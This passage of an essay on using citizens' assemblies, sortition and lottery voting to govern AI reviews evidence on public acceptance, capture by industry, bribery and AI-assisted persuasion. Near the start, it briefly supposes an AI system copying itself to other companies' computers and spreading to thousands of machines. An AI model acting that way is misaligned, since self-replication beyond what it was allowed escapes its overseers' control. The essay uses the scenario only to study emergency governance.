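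The essay argues that an assembly is the wrong body to diagnose an AI incident. If an AI system begins copying itself to other companies' computers, someone has to find out within hours how it did so, and the job needs specialised knowledge that assembly members rarely have. The essay does not claim that citizens could never understand such an incident.

For emergencies, the essay proposes that assemblies help set limits in advance, so that officials can act quickly within rules the public has already considered. An assembly might decide, for example, that a regulator can shut down an AI system for 14 days without a court order but cannot read users' private conversations, and must publish its reasons within a month. This seems a good division of labour, but two weeks may be far too short for a system that has spread to thousands of computers, even if it is plenty for a faulty chatbot. The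 assembly would therefore also need to decide in advance how officials could ask for more time and who could grant it.

Reviewing institutions after a crisis avoids the time pressure. The members can hear from the officials, the company and the people affected, and compare what happened with the rules. But they would also know how the crisis ended, and might judge officials by the outcome rather than by whether the risk they took was reasonable. Members could instead judge the decision from the evidence officials had at the time, before learning the outcome, though that would be hard to arrange after a famous disaster.

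### Secrets and speed

Some evidence about AI is secret because it could help attackers or a rival state. The essay mentions such information hazards as another reason to keep assemblies away from technical diagnosis, but they also make it harder for assemblies to review institutions. Members can hardly judge whether a shutdown was justified if they can't see the evidence of danger.

Sharing secrets with a large panel is risky. If each member has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking something, a panel of 100 has a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak, while a panel of 12 has a 6 per cent chance. But a panel of 12 represents the public much less reliably. Security vetting would reduce the danger, but people would no longer have equal chances, because anyone who failed it would have no chance of a seat. Or vetted specialists could read the evidence and answer the panel's questions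 about it, but then the panel would have to rely on the specialists' account of the facts.

AI also changes while people deliberate about it. The Belgian panel met too late to influence the AI Act, and the report on the November 2025 forum about AI glasses did not come out until June 2026. A standing council would avoid the delay of recruiting new people for every question. But members of Frazier's proposed council would serve for two years after three months of training, and much of what they learned about the technology could be out of date by the end. Their views on privacy or acceptable risk would probably last longer, which is another reason to give assemblies questions about values.

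### A decisive voter who has learned nothing

Under lottery voting, the person whose ballot decides the outcome may never have read a briefing or spoken to an expert. Before the 2025 forum, 62 per cent of participants could not correctly say what it means for a language model to hallucinate, and 88 per cent could not say what kind of data such models use. These percentages may well be higher among people who never volunteer for such events.

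Voters in a referendum are just as uninformed, but their errors largely cancel out if they are independent. In lottery voting a single ballot decides the outcome, so if each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, so does the decision. Even the panel with the shared briefing did better than a single ballot, at 80 per cent against 59. If most voters share the same mistake, a random ballot does better than a referendum, because it may come from the better-informed minority.

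Voters would also have little selfish reason to study the question. If all 270 million American adults voted, each ballot would have a 1 in 270 million chance of being drawn. Suppose the right decision is worth a trillion dollars to the country, and an hour of reading makes a voter 1 percentage point more likely to choose it. That hour would be worth about $37 to the country on average. A public-spirited citizen might think it worthwhile, but almost none of the $37 would go to the voter who did the reading.

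Someone who already has a seat has a much greater incentive to read. If she sits on a panel of 101 and the other members vote as if tossing coins, she has about an 8 per cent chance of breaking a tie. The same hour of reading would then be worth about $800 million to the country.

Organisers could combine the two methods by drawing people before the vote and training them, as in an enfranchisement lottery. If they drew only one person, he could spend months with the best experts and would have a strong reason to listen carefully. But he would decide alone, without other members to point out what he had missed.

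## Surveys and experiments on whether people not selected accept the result

Almost everyone affected by a panel's decision on AI would be an outsider to the panel. Surveys can measure whether outsiders accept the decision (its perceived legitimacy), but can't establish whether they have good reason to accept it (its normative legitimacy). People might accept a decision only because they don't know that a company rigged the draw, or reject a fair panel because they have never heard of sortition.

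### Support for replacing politicians

In spring 2020, a web survey asked people in 15 Western European countries whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians. On a scale from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), the average answer was about 4.3. Eighteen per cent of respondents chose 0 and 6 per cent chose 10. Earlier research had found more support for assemblies that only advise.

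Support was higher among people with less education, lower incomes and little confidence in their own grasp of politics. It was highest among people who thought badly of political elites, with a difference of 2.7 points between those with the most negative and most positive views. Assemblies seem to appeal most to people who are less likely to sit on them, since graduates volunteer more often than other people.

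The survey also included an experiment in which half the respondents learned what share of their compatriots agreed with them about immigration, European integration and social benefits. Among these respondents, those who learned that more people agreed with them were generally more willing to let an assembly decide. The difference between those with the least and the most agreement was 0.35 points on immigration and 1.38 on social benefits. This pattern is reasonable, because a large random panel will usually side with the majority unless deliberation changes its members' minds.

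A country's support was almost unrelated to how many national and regional assemblies it had held since 1990, so experience with assemblies seems to make little difference. French-speaking Belgium did have the highest median rating, 6, though, and Belgium has gone further than most countries in using assemblies. *Disadvantaged citizens’ support for the replacement of politicians* mentions a permanent, randomly selected regional assembly there.

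### How people react when they lose

People who get what they want tend to call almost any procedure fair, so experiments on people who don't are more revealing. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read an invented account of how the country had decided against their view. The accounts varied in whether an assembly had made a recommendation, whether the final decision followed it, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision.

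The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 to 10, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| How the final decision was made | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, no assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, overruling an assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum, no assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, overruling an assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |
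| Referendum, following an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |

A referendum did more than an assembly to help people accept losing. It raised fairness ratings by about 1.5 points, while an assembly raised them by about 1 point when the final decision followed its advice and by about half a point when it did not. An assembly whose advice was overruled had no clear effect on willingness to accept the decision. The positive effects of an assembly occurred mainly among people with little trust in politicians.

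The decision in the experiment always went against the respondent's view, so the assembly had disagreed with the respondent whenever its advice was followed and agreed whenever it was overruled. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of following an assembly's advice from the effect of hearing that a group of ordinary people had studied the question and disagreed with the respondent.

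The closest case in the table to a binding panel on AI is a parliament that follows an assembly. Losers rated that procedure well above parliament alone but a little below a referendum alone. They still knew, though, that elected politicians had made the final decision.

### When a government ignores the advice

In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2022), Van Dijk and Lefevere found that ignoring an assembly can be worse than never holding one. ("Mini-public" is the usual academic term for an assembly or a smaller citizens' panel.) They gave 3,102 people in Belgium invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel.

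The table compares the versions with a panel to a decision the government made after only internal discussion, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Government adopts both measures | Government adopts neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | no clear effect | −0.24 |

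When the government adopted only one of the two measures, ratings were between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than without a panel. This result is exploratory, but it could matter a great deal because partial adoption is common. In the 55 cases the OECD examined, governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some of them in about 50%, and none in about 10%.

The Irish experiment found no such harm from overruling an assembly. The two studies differ in country, subject and wording, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Outside an experiment, people may also disagree about whether a government has followed an assembly's advice. Germann and colleagues cite research showing that the French government rejected 53 per cent of the proposals from the country's climate convention and changed or weakened another 37 per cent. But Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemocracyNext,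 which promotes assemblies, says a later review found that the vast majority had entered law in some form. Both findings may be true if the government adopted weakened versions or returned to some proposals later.

### Size, selection and binding power

In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) tested several features of an assembly at once. They showed 2,039 people in Germany a short video about citizens' forums and arguments about how to design them. Each person then chose six times between two imaginary forums whose features varied at random.

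Respondents chose forums with binding power about 2.5 percentage points less often than forums that only advised elected officials. They preferred random selection to letting anyone volunteer, and a majority of 71 per cent to one of 52 per cent. They also liked forums that included both politicians and citizens. Respondents dissatisfied with politics were more open to binding power than others, but most were indifferent to it rather than in favour.

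Respondents were only slightly less likely to choose a forum if it had binding power. Agreeing with the forum's conclusion had a larger effect, making them about 6.5 points more likely to choose it. They were also more willing to let a forum handle climate policy or foreign aid than refugees or cryptocurrency. AI is technical, like cryptocurrency, but affects far more people, so these results don't show how respondents would have reacted to a forum on AI.

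Given options of about 20, 150 or 500 members, respondents valued a large forum about as much as a conclusion they agreed with. But a larger panel weakens the main attraction of sortition for the people selected, because each member has less control.

People outside an assembly also care about who its members are. In late 2022, 1,308 people in Ireland took part in another experiment about basic income, in which every participant was again on the losing side. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised ratings of fairness and acceptance by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The gain fell by about half when the assembly had 5 percentage points too many members who started out on the other side of the question, and it disappeared at 20 points too many. Having too many graduates also reduced the gain.

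Real panels can easily be this skewed. In the Norwegian poll on AI in public services, the share of graduates was 24 percentage points higher among those who took part than among everyone drawn. Organisers who publish figures like that may lose much of the acceptance they hoped to gain, but if they hide them, people may accept the panel because they don't know how skewed it is.

### Lottery voting and polls about AI

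None of these experiments tested lottery voting. In the Irish results, losers rated referendums highly, perhaps because everyone had a vote. That is somewhat encouraging for lottery voting, where everyone also has a vote. But in lottery voting, unlike in a referendum, people can lose even when most voters agree with them.

Lottery voting also creates more losers on average than a referendum. If opinion is split 60 to 40, an average of 48 per cent of voters would lose, compared with 40 per cent in a referendum. Minorities might still accept defeat more readily if they had a real chance of winning. Researchers could test this by adding a third version to the Irish experiment, in which one randomly drawn ballot makes the final decision.

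Polls show that Americans want action on AI, but provide less evidence about whom they would accept as the decision-maker. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. In another survey it cites, Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards.

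Rose, who used to work at Meta and helped set up its public forums with Stanford, uses these findings to argue for consulting the public. Under his plan, the public would set values and priorities, and experts would work out how to apply them. The survey suggests a gap in trust that an assembly could try to fill. But people who trust independent experts most may want those experts to decide, and Rose doesn't say whether the survey offered randomly selected citizens as an option.

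### Lafont's objection

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving panels binding power would require "blind deference" from everyone else. In Goldberg and Bächtiger's summary of her argument, outsiders can never know whether a panel's decisions will match their own interests, values and aims. They also didn't choose the members and can't vote them out. Having to obey the panel anyway would violate the principle that citizens govern themselves.

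Suppose a panel of 100 starts with the same split as the public, 60 to 40 against release, and after three months of study votes 70 to 30 in favour. A woman who opposes release and was not selected knows that at least 30 of the panel's 60 opponents changed their minds. She doesn't know whether she would have changed hers, and the decision binds her either way.

Defenders of assemblies can argue that members are more like the people who were not selected than politicians are. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, in *How minipublics can help democracy*, write that many citizens see a gap between politicians and themselves. Research that Van Dijk and Lefevere cite found that seeing members as "people like me" makes outsiders more willing to accept the assembly's decisions.

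That helps explain why people accept assemblies, but it does little to answer Lafont. The panel in the example resembled the public perfectly on the first day. Stone's point about collective representation implies that this resemblance belongs to the whole group, so an individual outsider can't infer from it what she would have concluded.

Landemore cites evidence that the public often agrees with assemblies afterwards. In her interview with Chwalisz, *Politics Without Politicians*, she says polls found majority support for 13 of the French climate convention's 14 main proposals. The exception was a lower speed limit on motorways, which also had the least support inside the convention. She adds that Irish voters followed their assemblies fairly closely in the referendums on abortion and same-sex marriage.

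These examples suggest that assemblies' views don't usually differ much from the public's. But people who already support a proposal don't have to defer to the assembly to accept it. Lafont's objection applies to the speed limit, where a binding convention would have imposed a rule that most people rejected.

### Reasons and referendums

When a panel publishes its reasons, other people can defer to it less blindly. In a recent Finnish experiment based on a real citizens' jury on climate policy, people who read the jury's recommendations and the reasons for them trusted the jury more. Details of how the organisers designed the process made no difference to their general trust.

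If the panel published its reasons, the woman in the example could see why 30 opponents changed their minds, and she might change hers too. If she didn't, she would understand the decision but still have to obey it. But she couldn't check the panel's most important reasons if it had relied on secret test results.

A referendum does much more to answer the objections of people who were not selected, because they can reject the panel's proposal. Voters in British Columbia rejected their assembly's plan for a new electoral system. In the Irish experiment, participants gave the highest ratings to procedures that combined an assembly with a referendum.

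Chwalisz objects that voters in a referendum give top-of-mind opinions on something assembly members have studied at length. This is a real drawback, although a short statement from the panel, like those in Oregon, might reduce it. The French convention could have asked for a referendum but chose not to. Landemore thinks its members wrongly believed, partly because of social media, that the public would vote against them.

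A referendum also takes away part of the influence that sortition was meant to offer, because panel members then control only the drafting. No existing authority could hold a vote of everyone on Earth.

People could instead vote on whether to have a binding panel. Landemore gives the example of Michigan, where a popular campaign changed the state constitution to have 13 ordinary voters draw electoral maps. If citizens can create and abolish a panel by vote, they defer to it less blindly, because they have judged the procedure and can withdraw their consent. People who voted against the panel would still have to accept its decisions, just as people who vote against a constitution have to accept decisions made under it.

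Elected politicians may refuse to share power even if the public would accept it. Landemore recalls that a member of the French citizens' assembly on end-of-life care asked why the assembly had less power than the climate convention. The president of the National Assembly answered that the citizens had "no legitimacy to decide".

### Taking the politics out of democracy

Other critics say that supporters of sortition and deliberation try to remove power relations from democracy. On this view, people usually form their political aims in parties, movements and civic associations that compete and bargain for years, rather than working them out alone and then reasoning calmly with strangers. The losers in one round keep cooperating because they expect a chance to win a later one. A temporary assembly can add to this process but can't replace it.

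These critics point to the algorithm that allocates donor kidneys in the United States, which can determine who lives and who dies. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families who had different ideas of fairness. The groups took a decade to come to understand one another and reach a compromise that most of them could accept, and they could hardly have come to that understanding in a few weekends.

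The objection about losers is persuasive because a panel that disbands after its decision leaves the losing side with nobody to bargain with, and a company that expects to lose has little reason to keep cooperating. The objection is weaker against lottery voting, but only when there are many decisions to win.

But lasting organisations leave people out too. Someone who can't miss a shift to attend an assembly is unlikely to spend ten years in meetings about an algorithm, and may never be invited to take part except by lot. Ten years may also be far too long for decisions about AI. An assembly could instead propose rules for parties, companies and campaigners to fight over, as in Ireland before its referendums. That seems a better answer to these critics than an assembly that tries to stay out of politics.

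### From imaginary decisions to a real one

These experiments are most useful for comparing procedures. Each respondent receives a version at random, so differences in ratings probably come from differences between the versions. It is much harder to use the experiments to predict how people would react to a real panel that allowed the release of self-designing AI.

A later government could cancel a basic income or spend the next transport budget differently, so the respondents were imagining defeats that might not last. An AI release that nobody can undo would be a permanent defeat for those who opposed it. Germann and colleagues found that the effects were no different among people who thought basic income was important or held strong opinions about it. That is mildly reassuring, but believing that a decision could kill your children is very different from thinking a welfare reform is important.

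A researcher could test whether permanence affects acceptance by telling half the respondents that a panel had approved the release for a one-year trial, and the other half that the release was permanent. If acceptance were much lower in the second group, the existing results would be a poor guide to irreversible decisions. The sample would also need to include people outside Western Europe, since results from Ireland, Belgium and Germany can't show whether people in India or China would accept a world panel.

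Saying one accepts a decision is also easier than obeying it. Another experiment found that involving a panel was unlikely to make people comply with measures in a health crisis, and that people who distrusted such panels might comply less after reading about one.

Average acceptance can rise even if the people whose acceptance matters most still refuse. In the Irish experiment, losers' average willingness to accept parliament's decision rose from 5.5 to 6.3 when the decision followed an assembly. A rise like that could help a government keep a tax or a speed limit in force, because those rules still work if a few people break them. But a ban on releasing self-designing AI could fail if a single company with enough computing power refused to accept it.

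## Evidence on who could capture a random body that deliberates on AI

A company that dislikes a panel's decision could refuse to obey it, but influencing the decision beforehand would usually be easier. Capture occurs when an interested party controls a body's decisions through the body's members, agenda, information or staff. Defenders of sortition often present it as a cure for capture, though some critics think it would make the problem worse.

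### Money before and after the draw

Guerrero (2021) argues in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* that capture begins with voters' ignorance. Most voters don't know what their representatives are doing, and couldn't easily tell whether it was good for them if they did. They therefore can't punish a representative who favours an industry at voters' expense. Some captured officials favour the industry knowingly, while others sincerely come to share its view because they mostly hear from its experts.

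A lottery removes two ways the AI industry could gain influence over a deliberative body. *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), a post on Equality by Lot, quotes an essay by Guerrero arguing that powerful interests can't influence who gets a seat if nobody runs for office. Members also have no re-election campaign to pay for, so it should be easier to check that nobody is buying them. An AI company can support promising politicians for years before they reach a legislature. But if officials draw 500 members by lot from 270 million American adults, each adult has a 1 in 540,000 chance of a seat. A company that supported 1,000 people in advance would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing even one of them selected.

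Lotteries have long been used to prevent capture. Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* describes how late medieval Italian republics drew lots to stop factions from manipulating elections, and how England and its American colonies used them to protect juries from powerful people. Many historical lotteries could offer this protection even though they drew from small, unrepresentative pools. It worked because nobody could predict or arrange the result, which doesn't require everyone to have an equal chance.

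Members can still sell their influence after the draw. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, imagine a trade group known for giving former legislators lucrative jobs. An elected politician who wants another term has to limit how much she does for the group against voters' interests. A member chosen by lot will leave office however she behaves, so she can do more for the group. The job is also tempting because her own honesty would do little to keep other members honest.

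How much this matters depends on whether re-election restrains politicians. If Guerrero is right that voters rarely notice favours to an industry, the restraint is weak, though it may still be better than none because voters do notice some scandals. Landa and Pevnick accept that elected representatives have considerable freedom to serve themselves and their allies. They also say their comparison is mainly theoretical because no lottocracy exists to study.

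They also warn against taking reassurance from deliberative polls that went well. Lobbyists have little reason to pressure people whose conclusions bind nobody, and British Columbia's assembly dealt with an electoral system, a subject without obvious winners and losers. The same caution applies to the Swiss and Belgian assemblies on AI, which could only give advice.

### How much pressure each member would face

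Suppose groups with an interest in American AI policy are willing to spend $50 for each of the country's 330 million people, or $16.5 billion. If fewer people decide the policy, the groups can spend more on each of them.

| Who decides | Spending per decision-maker |
|---|---|
| All 330 million people | $50 |
| A panel of 1,000 | $16.5 million |
| A panel of 500 | $33 million |
| A panel of 100 | $165 million |
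| One person whose name is public beforehand | $16.5 billion |

Real budgets would vary, because a rational company would spend no more than a favourable decision was worth to it. But even a small fraction of $33 million could pay for a team to study one panel member's worries, friends and debts.

Guerrero's main defence is a high salary, about $500,000 a year for a three-year term, which members would lose if they had prohibited contact with interested parties or took benefits from them before, during or after their service. Someone who cared only about expected income and had a 50 per cent chance of being caught would accept any bribe above $1.5 million. With a 90 per cent chance, the threshold would be $13.5 million. Guerrero's later book suggests a minimum salary of perhaps $100,000 a year, according to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*. At that salary, the two thresholds would be $300,000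 and $2.7 million. The threat of prison would raise them, and many people would refuse a bribe of any size.

A large panel is also harder to bribe in secret, because the briber has to approach more people. If a panel of 100 is split 60 to 40 against releasing self-designing AI, a company that wants a majority has to win over 11 opponents. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting the offer, there is a 9 per cent chance that nobody will. On a panel of 1,000 with the same split, the company has to win over 101 people, and the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 6 billion.

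This protection works only against explicit offers. If everybody already knows that the industry gives good jobs to former members who helped it, there is no offer to report.

### Drawing the name after the vote

A single person who decides for everyone would be the easiest target if their name became public before the decision. In the version of an enfranchisement lottery where one person trains for months before deciding, interested parties would have those months to reach that person. Lottery voting avoids this problem if everyone casts a secret ballot and officials then draw one, because nobody knows whose ballot will count until after it has been cast. If officials never learn or publish the voter's name, nobody can reward or punish that voter afterwards.

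Interested parties would then have to spread their money over the whole electorate again, but they would gain something even when the vote wasn't close. Suppose all 330 million people vote, 60 per cent are against release, and release is worth $10 billion to a company. Reaching each opponent costs $2, and one in ten changes sides. The campaign costs about $400 million and cuts opposition to 54 per cent.

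The company would still lose a referendum, but under lottery voting its chance of winning would rise by 6 percentage points, which is worth $600 million to it. Saunders considers it a strength of lottery voting that a minority improves its chance of winning with each person it persuades, but a company with a large advertising budget can improve its chance in the same way.

### Routes that bypass the members

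An interested party may not need to influence any member directly. If it controls the agenda, it can sometimes decide the outcome while every member votes honestly. Suppose a panel of 99 has three equal groups with these preferences:

- The first prefers a ban to licensing, and licensing to a state monopoly.
- The second prefers licensing to a state monopoly, and a state monopoly to a ban.
- The third prefers a state monopoly to a ban, and a ban to licensing.

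A ban beats licensing by 66 to 33, licensing beats a monopoly, and a monopoly beats a ban. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins. A company that wants licensing only has to persuade the chair to leave it out of the first vote.

Organised interests could also capture the panel through its agenda. In Guerrero's plan, members vote on their own agenda after hearing from experts, campaigners and the public. A Boston Review article argues that few people besides organised interests would have the time and money to prepare proposals, and that an industry could submit many of them to distract members from stricter regulation. For example, an AI company could propose so many rules on labels, translation and homework that members never got to the release of dangerous systems.

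Briefings may be an even cheaper target. As in the earlier example, a misleading briefing shared by all members can lead even a very large panel to the wrong answer. A company that could corrupt the one team writing the briefing would not need to bribe hundreds of members.

Choosing experts at random doesn't solve this problem if the pool is skewed. Boston Review describes a version of Guerrero's plan that might draw experts from a database. If 60 per cent of qualified AI specialists had financial ties to AI companies, most of a random draw of ten would have such ties 63 per cent of the time. The true share may be higher or lower, but the people who know most about the newest systems often work for the companies that build them.

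Bagg cites research on "information capture", in which professional regulators who rely on an industry for information often end up favouring it by default. He sees no reason why randomly chosen citizens would resist this any better. If a random legislature existed, he expects its facilitators would become extremely powerful and attract intense lobbying.

Civil servants could also gain power at the members' expense. Landa and Pevnick point out that new members would depend on permanent staff to explain existing laws, and that staff who disliked a policy could delay it until the next members arrived. In Frazier's plan for a council on AI constitutions, the federal body that screens submissions and tests models would outlast every council. Its staff could greatly influence which constitutions looked safe, even without bad intentions.

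Whoever pays for an assembly can influence it through its organisers. A firm that runs assemblies for a living wants more contracts, so it may avoid questions or speakers that would annoy a regular client. Its need to please clients may resemble a politician's need to please voters, which assembly members don't have.

### One organisation in several roles

The university that convened the Swiss assembly on AI also stood to gain from the assembly's proposal on research funding. The members may well have wanted more public research anyway, so this does not prove capture, but it is impossible to tell from the result how much the university's role contributed.

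The conflict of interest would be stronger if an AI company sponsored a binding panel on its own products, as Meta has sponsored advisory forums on chatbots and AI glasses. The company could propose questions about settings it was willing to change and leave out whether to release the product. It would also hold most of the evidence on the product's dangers, so even an independent expert might have to rely on the company's tests. If these ties were disclosed, members would know to be sceptical, but disclosure wouldn't give them another source of facts.

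Organisers could measure part of the effect by randomly dividing participants into two groups, giving both the same question, and letting the company's specialists brief only one. If the groups reached very different conclusions, organisers would know that the choice of experts mattered, though not which group was right. If both groups relied on the same misleading safety tests, the experiment would not reveal that the tests were misleading.

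A regulator could instead collect a levy from all AI companies and give the money to an independent body that runs the assembly. No company could then withdraw its share after an unwelcome decision. The regulator could also require companies to give outside specialists access to their models, which would reduce a company's control over the evidence more than a declaration of interests would.

### AI that persuades, summarises and moderates

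AI could make several of these routes easier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Unlike people asked for a donation, panel members would spend weeks hearing from both sides, so the results may not carry over to them. But the results still give reason to doubt that people can easily resist a persuasive AI.

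If software could prepare different arguments for each of a panel's 500 members, a company could lobby them individually without a team of lobbyists for each. Cheap persuasion also weakens the protection that lottery voting gets from drawing the name last, which forces persuaders to spread their money across all voters. A budget of $50 per voter is a serious limitation if it buys a few advertisements, but much less of one if it buys hours of personal conversation.

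Members might also expose themselves to a company's influence by asking a chatbot at home about a briefing they don't understand, since the chatbot's maker may be the company that the panel is regulating. Guerrero's rules would forbid members from meeting the company's lobbyists, but they would need a clause on whether using its chatbot also counts as contact. A complete ban on chatbots would be hard to enforce. Organisers could instead offer several models from different companies, keep records of the questions and answers with members' consent, and let experts correct errors in front of the whole panel.

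Some organisers want to use AI inside the assembly as well. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies*, McKinney identifies eleven possible uses over an assembly's life and recommends caution. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) distinguish tools that strengthen people's ability to deliberate from tools that deliberate for them. Their paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often AI tools distort a discussion.

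One of the main concerns is that organisers can feed transcripts into a language model and present the summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners describe this as putting a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. If the model turns "we don't trust the company's tests" into "members want more transparency", the panel may approve a much weaker demand than it meant to make. Chwalisz and colleagues prefer first drafts that a facilitator checks and the group then revises together.

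They also criticise AI moderators that decide who speaks and apply rigid time limits whatever the context. A separate risk is that sharing one AI moderator across tables could make an assembly easier to capture. Suppose an assembly has ten tables, and each human facilitator has an independent 10 per cent chance of favouring the company. The chance that most tables have a biased facilitator is about 1 in 6,800. If one AI system moderates all ten tables and has the same 10 per cent chance of bias, there is a 1 in 10 chance that every table is affected.

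Even tools that Chwalisz and colleagues consider helpful can give their operators control. Software that filters and ranks members' questions for experts would save time, but whoever controlled the ranking could keep an awkward question about a failed safety test from reaching the top. Publishing every question and letting members restore the ones they care about would reduce this risk. Organisers could also have people check a random sample of automated translations, since most members couldn't notice a mistake themselves.

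### Which defence closes which route

A verifiable draw, such as the live one in Michigan, protects the selection of members from tampering. It can't prevent volunteers from misreporting their traits to improve their odds, and it doesn't protect members from pressure after they are selected.

Verification is even more important for lottery voting, because whoever rigs the draw decides the outcome. The result alone would be poor evidence of cheating. Suppose an option with 1 per cent support wins, and the chance beforehand that someone would rig the draw in its favour was 1 in 1,000. The chance that the win was fraudulent would be only about 9 per cent. Observers would need to check the ballots, the equipment and the draw itself, without being able to link the winning ballot to a person.

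Secret votes inside a panel make bribes less reliable, because the briber can't check how a member voted. A commenter in *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) notes that this helps less if debates are public, since lobbyists can reward people for what they say. A company could also promise to reward every member if the panel approves a release, without needing to know who voted for it. Closing the debates would hide individual speeches but make it harder for outsiders to judge the panel's reasons.

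Short terms give lobbyists less time to get to know members, but they also make members depend more on staff and on whoever runs their training. Landa and Pevnick see no easy solution, since longer terms would reduce that dependence but give lobbyists more time. A short-term panel can be both independent and reasonably well informed only if its task is narrow.

Parallel panels are useful against a biased briefing or facilitator if each panel has its own. They are less useful against bribery. Suppose three panels of 100 people are each split 60 to 40 against release, and two of the three must approve it. A company would have to win over 11 opponents on each of two panels, or 22 people in total. If the same 300 people sat on a single panel that decided by majority, the company would have to win over 31. Requiring all three panels to approve would raise the number to 33. Separate briefing teams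 also protect better against honest mistakes than against a rich company, which can look for the teams most willing to take its money.

Hearing experts argue opposing sides makes a random body less dependent on a supposedly neutral briefing. Bagg prefers advocates who represent their sides openly, as in a trial, because they can't hide an interest behind a claim to be neutral. This works well only if both sides can afford good advocates and see the same evidence. An AI company could hire the best specialists to argue against a small charity that had never had access to its models, so the procedure would need public funding and a right to inspect the evidence.

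Bans on later employment address the revolving door most directly. Landa and Pevnick doubt that any rules could stop every subtle reward, such as a job with a friendly supplier. They also expect strong penalties to change who agrees to serve, because cautious people would decline. AI makes the ban harder to design. A five-year ban on working for the largest AI developers would be fairly clear, but a ban covering every firm that benefits from AI policy could exclude former members from much of the economy.

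Boston Review adds that politicians could face the same ban, so the ban alone is no reason to prefer a lottery to elections. A lottery still has the distinctive advantage that nobody can choose or groom its members in advance. Bagg proposes that randomly chosen citizens oversee officials instead of writing laws, to keep that advantage without giving staff too much power. His citizen oversight juries would meet for a few days or weeks, hear advocates for both sides, and decide whether an official ruling had favoured a private interest over a defined public one. Service would be compulsory to reduce self-selection.

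In the case of AI, a jury might review a regulator's decision to let a company release a self-designing system. The law could require proof that outside specialists had tested the system and that it had stayed under human control. If the regulator had waived the tests as a favour to the company, the jury could overturn the approval or send it for further review. Bagg thinks the threat of such reviews would make capture much rarer.

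This proposal seems the most resistant to capture, but it gives less influence to the people drawn. Jurors could stop a release that broke the rules, but legislators and regulators would still set those rules. If an AI company had already captured the people who wrote the law, the jury would have little to enforce.
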